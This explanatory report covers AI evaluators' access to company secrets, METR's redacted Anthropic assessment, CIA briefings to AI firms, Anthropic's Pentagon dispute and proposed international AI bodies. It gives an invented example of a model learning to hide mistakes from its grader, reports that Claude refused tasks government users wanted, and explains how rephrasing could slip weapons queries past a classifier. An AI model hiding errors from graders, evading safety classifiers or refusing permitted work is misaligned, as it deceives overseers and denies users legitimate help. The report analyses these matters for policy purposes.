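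Agreeing on a scope protects secrets unrelated to the assessment, much as need-to-know rules do inside a government. But it also means the company helps decide in advance where the assessor can look. An assessor who reviews only tests may never see the training run that caused a problem. Apollo Research got OpenAI's permission to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn which areas it could not examine.

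### What METR could not publish

The first large test of the two promises came on 5 November, when METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Faster research would bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees.

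METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

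The main measure in the remaining public evidence, an index that combines scores on many tests, suggests that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR, which saw all the evidence, still would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The private evidence therefore seems to have made METR more confident that research had sped up, without giving it a very precise estimate of how much.

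*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the redactions suggest a stronger case than METR could make in public. That may be reading too much into them, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Mowshowitz's better point is that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow progress, which readers need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

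An evaluator can sometimes correct a misleading statement without revealing the evidence. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version, where it thought the speed-up might plausibly be more than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but readers would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to two.

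METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the figures meant. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Someone who read only the public report would have had trouble reaching that view.

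METR has also judged whether a company's redactions were reasonable. In an October 2025 review of another Anthropic report, METR read the private version and found that the reasons Anthropic gave in public justified the redactions on balance. Such checks are useful even if they make nothing secret public, because a company has less reason to redact a passage merely for being embarrassing if it knows someone will compare the two versions.

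### A finding that would reveal a training method

This invented example shows where an evaluator's choices become difficult. A company normally trains its model by grading the work at the end of each task. It finds that training costs much less if a second model also grades the work halfway through. An evaluator then finds that the new method teaches the model to hide its mistakes from the grader. In 200 test tasks, the model trained with the new method hides a mistake 18 times, compared with four times for the model trained with the old one.

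A rival that read the full finding would learn the cheaper method, so the company redacts the description of the halfway grading and the amount it saved. The company also wants to remove the two test results. The evaluator should resist this, because the results embarrass the company but would hardly help a rival.

The public summary might then state that a change in training raised the share of tasks with a hidden mistake from 2% to 9%, that the company redacted what the change was, and that the evaluator's explanation depends on the redacted information. Customers would learn that they should check the model's work more carefully. But another company using the same method would not learn that it was dangerous, because the summary would not identify the method.

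Even this summary reveals something useful to rivals. If they were considering five ways to make training cheaper and could see that only one would reward a model for hiding mistakes, they would know which one to try. The evaluator could leave out the link to training and report only that the new model hides more mistakes, but readers would then not know that the cause might affect other models.

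A confidential report to a public authority could solve part of this problem. The authority would read the full explanation and could then ask every developer to run the same 200 tasks and report the results. This would uncover the fault in any model that had it without revealing how the first company trained its own. If the authority instead warned the industry about halfway grading, it would make that secret public.

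The evaluator would need permission to send the report. METR works with the British AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, but those relationships alone don't entitle it to hand over a company's secrets. California's whistleblower rules protect certain employees, so they would probably not cover an outside evaluator who acted without the company's consent. A contract should therefore name the authority, list the kinds of finding the evaluator may report to it and specify whether the company will be notified. The evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report so that the authority could later confirm it had received the original.

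The choice of authority matters too. The European Commission can make companies respond and has a legal duty to protect what it receives. The American testing centre, CAISI, can't compel anyone, and a company might worry about who else in the government would see the report. Congress could bypass all these arrangements by demanding the documents, and a company should assume that Congress might publish them. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to obtain METR's full report on Anthropic.

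### How evaluators keep secrets, and nearly lose them

An evaluator that works with several rival companies could reveal one company's plans to another, even without handing over a document. METR (2026) described in February how it tries to prevent this. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New staff use mock conversations to practise responding to awkward questions.

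METR lists easy mistakes that can reveal a secret. A meeting title may appear on a screen outside the room, and an employee's bets on a public forecasting site may signal inside knowledge. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a particular model, since people could then work out which models it does have.

Under the same policy, staff should avoid sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as saying that no company is close to building a system with a certain ability. This protects the companies, but a METR researcher who knows something worrying can't correct mistakes in the public debate in conversation and has to wait for a report that the company may redact.

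These rules don't help much against hackers. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's software silently switched off the login requirement, and an intruder asked one of the agents for the password-like key it used to reach an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the intruder used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, according to METR (2026). The developer had given METR the credits for free, so nobody received a bill that would have revealed the theft.

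The key worked only for public models, and that researcher had no access to sensitive material. A second incident, in May, came closer to exposing company secrets. METR had accidentally put some sensitive model data into a database that outsiders could reach through a bug in a public website. Attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time accessed the vulnerable page. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers didn't find it.

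METR deserves credit for publishing these accounts, though it first showed the text to several AI companies and made small changes to the wording. The incidents also support having evaluators work on site. Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment, and OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure environment on its premises, so the most sensitive files need not leave the company. However, the company may be able to watch which files the evaluators open and guess what they suspect.

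### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who feel free to talk, because much of what evaluators need to know is not written down. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

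The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

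Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to work with an evaluator can still send it something the company had not agreed to share. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without seeing the messages and the policies. But if experienced researchers and their employer could disagree about what staff may tell METR, less experienced employees will probably say as little as possible.

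A company can reduce this risk by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and whom to ask when they are unsure. It could also promise not to punish honest mistakes, as the Federal Aviation Administration did for pilots who reported their own. The protocols OpenAI announced five weeks after the dismissals cover employee discussions and dispute resolution. Their value will depend on whether employees who follow them can count on keeping their jobs.

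### Auditors by the end of December

Evaluators may soon work with more companies. In late September 2026, after meeting President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to bring in outside evaluators, monitor what their models can do, give the responsible staff enough authority and have an independent board committee review progress. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

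In early December, the companies each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They aim to have minimum internal standards in place and hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that no deadline requires the auditors to finish anything.

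A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gives its auditor very little access. Financial auditors follow detailed accounting rules, but Anthropic acknowledged in September that embedded evaluators had no standards for what they should see or how they should report it. Two companies could both announce that they had passed an audit even if one auditor had read internal training records and the other had only questioned a finished model.

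The companies will also choose their auditors and often pay them. Accounting firms have long faced this conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that hid much of its debt. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture expected to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. With a pooled fund, companies would share the cost and find it harder to reward a lenient auditor.

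METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. It could afford to work unpaid because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August (METR). Donors are unlikely to fund that much work at every company, so most auditors will probably need another source of income.

### A company can withdraw access

Within a week of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, promising to embed evaluators, critics were questioning whether the plan could work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had cited bank supervision as a precedent, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

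Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties may help evaluators learn what is happening inside a company, but they also make it more awkward to publish something that would hurt a friend's employer.

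The threat of losing access can weaken an evaluator's report if the company can end the work silently. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a damaging report would do the company 30 units of harm, throwing out the evaluator in public would do 50, and ending the work silently would do 5. A company that can leave silently will do so before the report appears, and an evaluator that foresees this may soften the report until it does less than 5 units of harm. If the company can leave only in public, the evaluator can publish the full report and keep its access.

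METR's experience in the early 2026 pilot fits this account. METR wrote that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that weren't central to its assessment or easy to defend. Each decision may have been reasonable, but readers can't check what METR left out.

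The newer arrangements are harder to end quietly because the companies announced them. If METR's six people left Anthropic next month, journalists would ask why. But a company can let a short agreement expire, as Transluce's will after six weeks and Apollo Research's after four months. Not renewing a pilot attracts less attention than ending one early, so evaluators need the right to say whether they asked to continue and who refused.

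METR has published criticism despite the threat of losing access. It disputed Anthropic's account of its warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed. Its staff also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents, and it published reports on both. A company that wanted only a favourable verdict would probably have chosen a different evaluator.

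These reports show that METR can tell the public unwelcome things, but Gyges is right that it can't make a company act on them. A company's power to withdraw access also matters most when the stakes are highest. If it had just found something very dangerous in its own model, it might decide that public suspicion would do it less harm than the evaluator's report. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. Because the first four companies are publicly known, outsiders would notice if one were missing.

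## Classified knowledge in the hands of AI companies

A government can stop sharing classified information with an AI company it no longer trusts, just as an AI company can end an evaluator's access. The government also sets much stricter conditions than any AI company has set for METR. Those conditions now matter to the whole industry, because American agencies want leading companies to receive classified intelligence and to supply models for classified work.

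### How a company gets permission to hold secrets

To hold classified information, an American company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it and show that a contract requires access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's record, managers and owners. If satisfied, it grants a facility clearance, which despite its name covers the company as an organisation. The top executive and the managers responsible for security also need personal clearances. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for access up to Top Secret.

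A company needs approval beyond its facility clearance to keep classified information on its premises, and staff at many cleared firms read it in government offices instead. To store the most sensitive intelligence, a company needs an approved room with alarms and soundproofed walls, where phones are banned. Computers in the room connect only to classified networks, which are separate from the internet. An AI company can also use classified data centres that cloud firms such as Amazon run for the government.

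Only US citizens can get a full security clearance, and many AI researchers are foreign. A few people at an AI company may therefore know a secret and be unable to explain to most of their colleagues why they want to change a project.

Foreign investors are a further problem. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, have both invested in OpenAI, for example. A company seeking clearance must disclose significant foreign shareholdings, debts and income. If a foreign owner could influence it, the government usually requires one of these arrangements:

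| Foreign owner's position | Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to choose a director | Board resolution | The board formally bars the owner from classified information |
| A seat on the board, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American with no ties to the owner joins the board |
| Control of the company | Special security agreement | Such outsiders must outnumber the owner's directors, and the most sensitive secrets may need extra approval |
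| Control, but the company needs wide access | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans cast the owner's votes |

These agreements require annual reviews and limit visits and emails between the company and its owner. They make the company's promise fairly credible, because the government can inspect the company and end its classified work after a breach. The company has no similar right to inspect the government.

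### The CIA's briefings on Chinese AI

On 8 December 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA was briefing leading American AI companies on China's AI work. The newspaper described the material as "some top-secret intelligence and analysis" meant to help the companies keep their lead, according to Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). Kommersant's *WP узнала о передаче американским разработчикам ИИ секретных данных ЦРУ* (2026) adds that a serving official said the CIA had set up a special unit for the purpose.

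The reported recipients are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. But The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) notes that the *Post* could not independently establish which firms were taking part or how much they were learning. The CIA declined to comment.

The biggest unknown is what the briefings contain. A warning that Chinese hackers are trying to steal Google's model weights would be unremarkable, since American agencies have long warned companies about such threats. An estimate of when a Chinese laboratory will release its next model would help its competitors plan. Details of the laboratory's secret training method would be a stolen trade secret.

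#### The policy against helping companies

American spies have collected foreign commercial secrets for decades, but the government has said it will not pass those secrets to American firms to help them compete. President Obama put this into a directive in 2014. In 2022 President Biden's Executive Order 14086 prohibited the use of signals intelligence to collect foreign trade secrets for the competitive advantage of American companies.

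The US ban on spying to give companies a commercial advantage has many exceptions. *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (Baker, 2025) explains that agencies may steal commercial secrets for government policymakers, use intelligence to catch foreign firms paying bribes, and share intelligence with companies for any purpose other than commercial advantage. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thinks so many exceptions leave the United States with little claim to the moral high ground.

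The administration could therefore argue that staying ahead of China in AI is a matter of national security, and that any commercial benefit is incidental. Officials told the *Post* that even private Chinese technology companies ultimately answer to the state. That may be a reason to spy on them, but it doesn't justify giving the results to their competitors. The 2022 order also covers only signals intelligence, so it might not apply to reports from human spies. The *Post* wrote that the briefings "appear to break" with the policy, and the public evidence probably doesn't support a much stronger claim.

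#### The case for sharing

David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued for change two months earlier in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay. He writes that the old policy made sense when government programmes produced most of the technology that mattered for national security and the United States was far ahead. Private companies now produce much of it, and China is catching up. Cohen cites a count of 224 Chinese espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half aimed at commercial technology.

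The count shows that China steals a great deal, but not that the United States would gain as much by doing the same, since a country that is ahead has less to learn from its rivals. The argument for doing so is stronger where Chinese laboratories have found cheaper ways to train models, because even a leading company could save money by using those methods.

Cohen wants the government to lift the ban openly and make rules that keep the intelligence from serving partisan or personal ends. According to *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, he would have the government spy only on companies from adversaries such as China and Russia, and share the results only in named fields of advanced technology. The reported briefings have gone ahead without any such published rules.

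Briefings might also improve safety. A company that believes a Chinese rival is three months behind may cut its tests short, but would have time to finish them if it learned the gap was a year. This works only if the intelligence is accurate, and the companies have no good way to check it. The CIA chooses what to tell them, so it could make them hurry by passing on the most alarming reports. Nobody has shown that it does this, but critics of intelligence sharing with international organisations worry about the same control over the "spigot" of information.

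#### Why a company may find the secrets hard to use

Suppose the CIA tells a cleared executive that a Chinese laboratory has halved its training costs by changing the order in which its model sees the data. The executive can't repeat this to uncleared engineers, but could tell them to run experiments on data order. The engineers would soon guess that somebody had a tip. If the company then announced a similar saving, the Chinese laboratory might start looking for a spy. The CIA could lose its source, and that loss may well outweigh the value of cheaper training.

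More readers also mean a greater risk of leaks. In the earlier model, the yearly risk was about 5% with ten readers, and it would rise to about 22% with ten readers at each of five companies.

Another difficulty, according to Baker, is that spies don't know which commercial secrets are useful, so each company would have to keep telling them what it needs. Baker expects that intelligence officers would have to spend time in companies' executive offices and laboratories. An AI company that asks the CIA how Chinese engineers solved a problem reveals that it hasn't solved the problem itself. These conversations could therefore give the CIA a detailed picture of each company's weaknesses, and no published rule limits what the CIA may do with that information.

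#### Favouritism, retaliation and foreign customers

Government lawyers have resisted commercial spying for decades, partly because they couldn't say who should get the results. If the CIA briefs five companies, a start-up competing with them has reason to complain. It may have been left out because its security is poor, because it has a foreign investor or because it has no friends in the White House, and outsiders can't tell which. Baker, who favours a cautious trial, would require recipients to have clearances, audited computer security and limits on foreign influence. Publishing such conditions would make favouritism easier to spot, but would also give an advantage to companies that can afford to meet them.

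Intelligence officers may also be tempted to sell what they collect. Baker suspects that Chinese military hackers sold what they collected, and that this helps explain why China's leaders moved much of their work to another agency, but admits that this is a guess.

China had threatened to respond even before the *Post*'s story. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that Chinese firms in AI, computer chips and biotechnology were legitimate targets. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported that the remarks raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders. China's commerce ministry said it had "ample means" to respond and mentioned the country's Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). After the *Post*'s story, the foreign ministry promised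 to protect Chinese companies' rights but announced no specific measures (Global Times, *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms*, 2026).

If China retaliates, it may not hit the companies that got the most help. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing has few ways to hurt their sales there. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. China already spies on American companies, so more spying may be a less serious threat than arrests or trade restrictions.

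The effect on other foreign customers could be more lasting. After Crypto AG and the 2013 disclosures, a hospital in Germany or a ministry in Brazil will probably wonder what an AI company gives the CIA in return for the agency's briefings. The company may give nothing, but it can't easily prove this when the arrangement is secret. A company that refused the briefings would have a similar problem, because the newspapers have named it anyway.

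Peter Chase, a former American diplomat quoted by Guancha, warns that innovators may stop seeking patents from a government known for giving stolen technology to its own companies. His warning applies better to secrets that never become public, since patent offices publish most applications. A French or South Korean developer might reasonably hesitate to let American officials test an unreleased model if other American officials pass foreign secrets to its competitors.

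### Sharing nuclear knowledge without the design

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA built in 2025 shows how a company can use secret knowledge without receiving most of it. The NNSA gave Anthropic only a list of warning signs, not the weapons knowledge it was based on. Anthropic shared test scores without sharing any customer conversations.

The list of signs is still worth protecting, because someone who had it could phrase questions to avoid them. But it would be far less useful to a bomb-maker than the facts the NNSA withheld. It works like the tearline on an intelligence report, except that it tells the reader what to look for instead of giving a less sensitive version of the secret.

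In the test, the classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons queries. A determined user could rephrase a question, and if each attempt independently had a 5.2% chance of getting through, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of ten did. But the classifier would almost certainly flag some of the other attempts, which would give Anthropic a reason to investigate the account. The classifier is therefore better at finding suspicious users than at blocking every dangerous question.

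The classifier raised no false alarms on the harmless test prompts, but that doesn't rule out a significant false-alarm rate in real use. If 150 of the test prompts were harmless, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. At that rate, 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics would produce 2,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real bomb-makers. This helps explain why Anthropic had to add a second check.

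Neither side can fully check the other's work. Anthropic can't tell whether the NNSA left an important sign off the list, and the NNSA can't see how often the classifier misses something in real conversations. They accepted this because each had more to lose by handing over its main secret. The same method could probably work for other dangers that experts can describe by outward signs, but it would not help a company that needs to understand the secret itself.

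### When a model's maker cannot see its use

A company that puts its model on a classified network takes the opposite risk, because it hands over something valuable and can't watch what happens to it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the military began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's business partners.

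Anthropic can detect harmful requests on its public service as they arrive and sometimes block them. Claude Gov's monitor can't block requests and only gives each one a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. The San Francisco court found that the company's rules for military users were "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither see how the military used the model nor enforce the rules technically.

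Anthropic is in a weak position because it has almost no chance of catching anyone who breaks the rules. It might learn of a breach from a newspaper or a whistleblower, but an official who revealed a classified operation to report it would risk prison.

Through training, the company can keep some control over how its model is used without monitoring that use. A model trained to refuse certain tasks will usually refuse them on any network. But refusals are imprecise, because a request to search phone records can look the same whether the targets are foreign soldiers or American protesters. Refusals also give the customer reason to worry that the model will refuse something important.

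The terms of the Pentagon's deals with AI companies were largely secret until September 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses including combat, intelligence and logistics. One document concerns OpenAI's work on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents for the other three companies.

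All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, so the companies' engineers may learn a good deal about what the military wants. But the military's description of its plans can't replace a record of what it did.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, so the dispute concerned a small part of what the department might do with Claude.

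On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits, arguing that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. The department applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

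The San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The department had first argued that Anthropic might still have secret access to Claude after installation, but it later accepted that the company had none. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the department in the press. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

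On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second label, upholding it by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users wanted, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation.

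The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. They also emphasise different kinds of control. Anthropic can't reach into a classified network and switch Claude off, which weakens the sabotage argument. But it decides how to train the model before delivery, so the military had some reason to worry about unexpected refusals. That worry is a much better reason to choose another supplier than to tell contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

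Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling. Meanwhile, the military could keep Claude out of its systems, and part of the government called Anthropic a security risk, even though the CIA was reportedly briefing the company, among others, and apparently trusting it with top-secret intelligence.

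An auditor with a security clearance could ease distrust on both sides. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so the auditor could read the requests with the highest scores and tell Anthropic only whether the military had kept to the contract. Anthropic would learn nothing about the operations, and the military would not have to fear that an outsider could interrupt them. The auditor would need protection from dismissal, since President Trump fired at least 15 of the government's internal watchdogs in January 2025, including the one for the Defense Department. Companies may also find it hard to insist on such an auditor. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the military had many other suppliers that had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

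## Proposals for an international body that holds AI secrets

An auditor with an American security clearance might settle a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but could not reassure China about an American model. Several researchers have therefore proposed international bodies that would receive AI secrets from rival states. None exists yet, so this section compares how each would handle the same hypothetical case.

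Suppose an engineer in a Chinese data centre secretly tells American intelligence that a company there used 5 × 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic) in a training run, breaking an agreed limit of 10^24. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second at half its top speed, so the company would have needed roughly 3,900 of them for 30 days. Few people could know about the run, so a detailed accusation might expose the engineer.

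### A treaty run by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop companies from building AI much more capable than people until it is safe, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission. Clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in monitored buildings. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take four years to reach the 10^24 limit.

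A technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council could act only if both agreed, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

A country would have to show the body all the code and data for a training run that needed permission before starting it. Staff would read them under supervision, and inspectors could not take data away. But the country would also have to hand over copies of the model on request, including the finished version, so the body could end up with an archive of model weights.

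Article X requires the body to protect state and company secrets, but also to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Under Article XIII, countries will not get access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. That exception presumably covers the archive, but a real treaty would have to make this clear.

The duty to pass everything on would discourage other countries from sharing intelligence. If Japan had supplied the engineer's report, the body would have to show it to China. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the third-party rule from intelligence agreements, but the body couldn't follow that rule while it had to tell two governments everything. The engineer could also report directly to the body. It must protect informants' identities, so the draft would need to exempt their names from the duty to pass everything on.

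The United States would probably keep the report to itself and ask China for an explanation, which China would have to give within five days. The United States could also request a challenge inspection. If the Council approved one, China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, although both countries would first have to accept the individual inspectors. But the Council must approve by consensus, so China could block an inspection of its own company. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

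If China refused, the draft would allow the United States to act on "credible evidence", with sanctions first and sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The Council would review the action afterwards, so a country could bomb a data centre because of a report that no neutral expert had read. The false intelligence about Iraq in 2003 shows how serious this flaw is.

The body's director could publish detailed information if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Almost any finding about forbidden training could meet that test, so companies would have little assurance that their secrets would stay private. But China could presumably veto publication in this case.

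### Sharing between national institutes

A less ambitious approach builds on the government institutes that already test AI models. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should share with an international network of similar institutes, which did not include China.

An institute would first ask whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, expertise or agreement. It would then ask whether the information belongs to a company, and whether a leak would threaten national security or help someone build more capable models. It would use the answers to sort information into three categories.

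| Category | What the institutes should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share by default | Testing standards, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts, test results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Withhold from the network, but perhaps tell a close ally | Test results shared before release, model weights, reports of hacking at AI companies |

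The same test result moves into a less sensitive category once the model is on sale, because competitors can then learn less from the result. Detailed methods stay in the middle category because instructions for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities would also help anyone trying to use those abilities.

The drawback of this caution is that other governments would learn least about the models they have had no chance to examine. Thurnherr's main reason for caution is that companies could stop cooperating with institutes that can't compel them to share. Having more readers also increases the risk of a leak, which in the earlier model rises from about 10% a year with 20 readers at two institutes to 39% with 100 readers at ten.

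Pistillo and Stix propose that institutes share more information before a model is released. They divide the path to a dangerous ability into zones, the last of which ends at a red line, and assign early signs of danger to each zone. A scale for hacking, for example, could start with exploiting a known flaw, continue with finding a new one and end with breaking into a defended network unaided. As a model moved up the scale, the institutes would have to protect the information better, and they could share it with a foreign institute only if that institute offered adequate protection.

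The zones sensibly match protection to the damage a leak could do, but the most alarming findings would therefore reach the fewest countries. Even the fact that a certain company's model had entered the last zone would be worth protecting, since a spy who learned it would know what to steal.

Neither proposal would help much with the engineer's report. The report is too sensitive for the network by Thurnherr's test, so the United States might tell only Britain, and neither country could inspect the data centre. An early-warning system also depends on companies reporting honestly, and a company hiding a training run would not do so.

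### An agency that certifies regulators

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would mainly check whether governments regulate their own AI companies properly, whereas many proposals for an "IAEA for AI" involve inspectors visiting companies. The agency might later try out inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified regulator could not import the most advanced chips. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits governments' supervision of airlines rather than the airlines themselves.

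This design is the most attractive to companies because their secrets could stay with a government that already has power over them. The agency would mainly need the regulator's rules and records. Belfield also describes a check for undeclared training in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared job may not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about what it is computing.

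In the engineer's case, the agency could include the suspected data centre in a routine audit of the Chinese regulator, without telling China that anyone had complained. If 3,900 chips had been in use for a month and the regulator had no record of the work, it would have to explain why.

But a regulator that wanted to protect a national champion could supply false records. The agency's penalty, a ban on imports, is also weakest against the countries that matter most. China makes its own AI chips, and American companies design most of the world's best ones, so China and the United States could withstand a ban better than Brazil could.

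| Design | What it would receive | Who could read it | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Code, data, models and tips from member countries | Its staff, the United States and China | Details that might help prevent human extinction |
| Network of institutes | Standards and some test results from Britain and the United States | Member institutes | Not covered |
| Zones | Early signs of danger from companies, through national institutes | Institutes with adequate security | Not covered |
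| Certifying agency | Mainly regulators' records | Presumably its own staff | Presumably which countries it had certified |

### Members, staff, storage and intelligence

*How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposed agreements published in 2026, found that many measures for detecting and punishing violations recur across them. The designs above show no such pattern in their rules about who may see the evidence.

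A council of two governments can decide quickly and has few members who could leak, but the accused country can block any action. A larger council could outvote the accused, but more governments would then expect to see the evidence. One solution is to show the evidence to a single trusted person. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants, which might need approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. The judge could study the engineer's report, question American officials and order a search without telling China who the source was. China would have to accept the judge before any accusation arose, when it would have less reason to insist on a friendly one.

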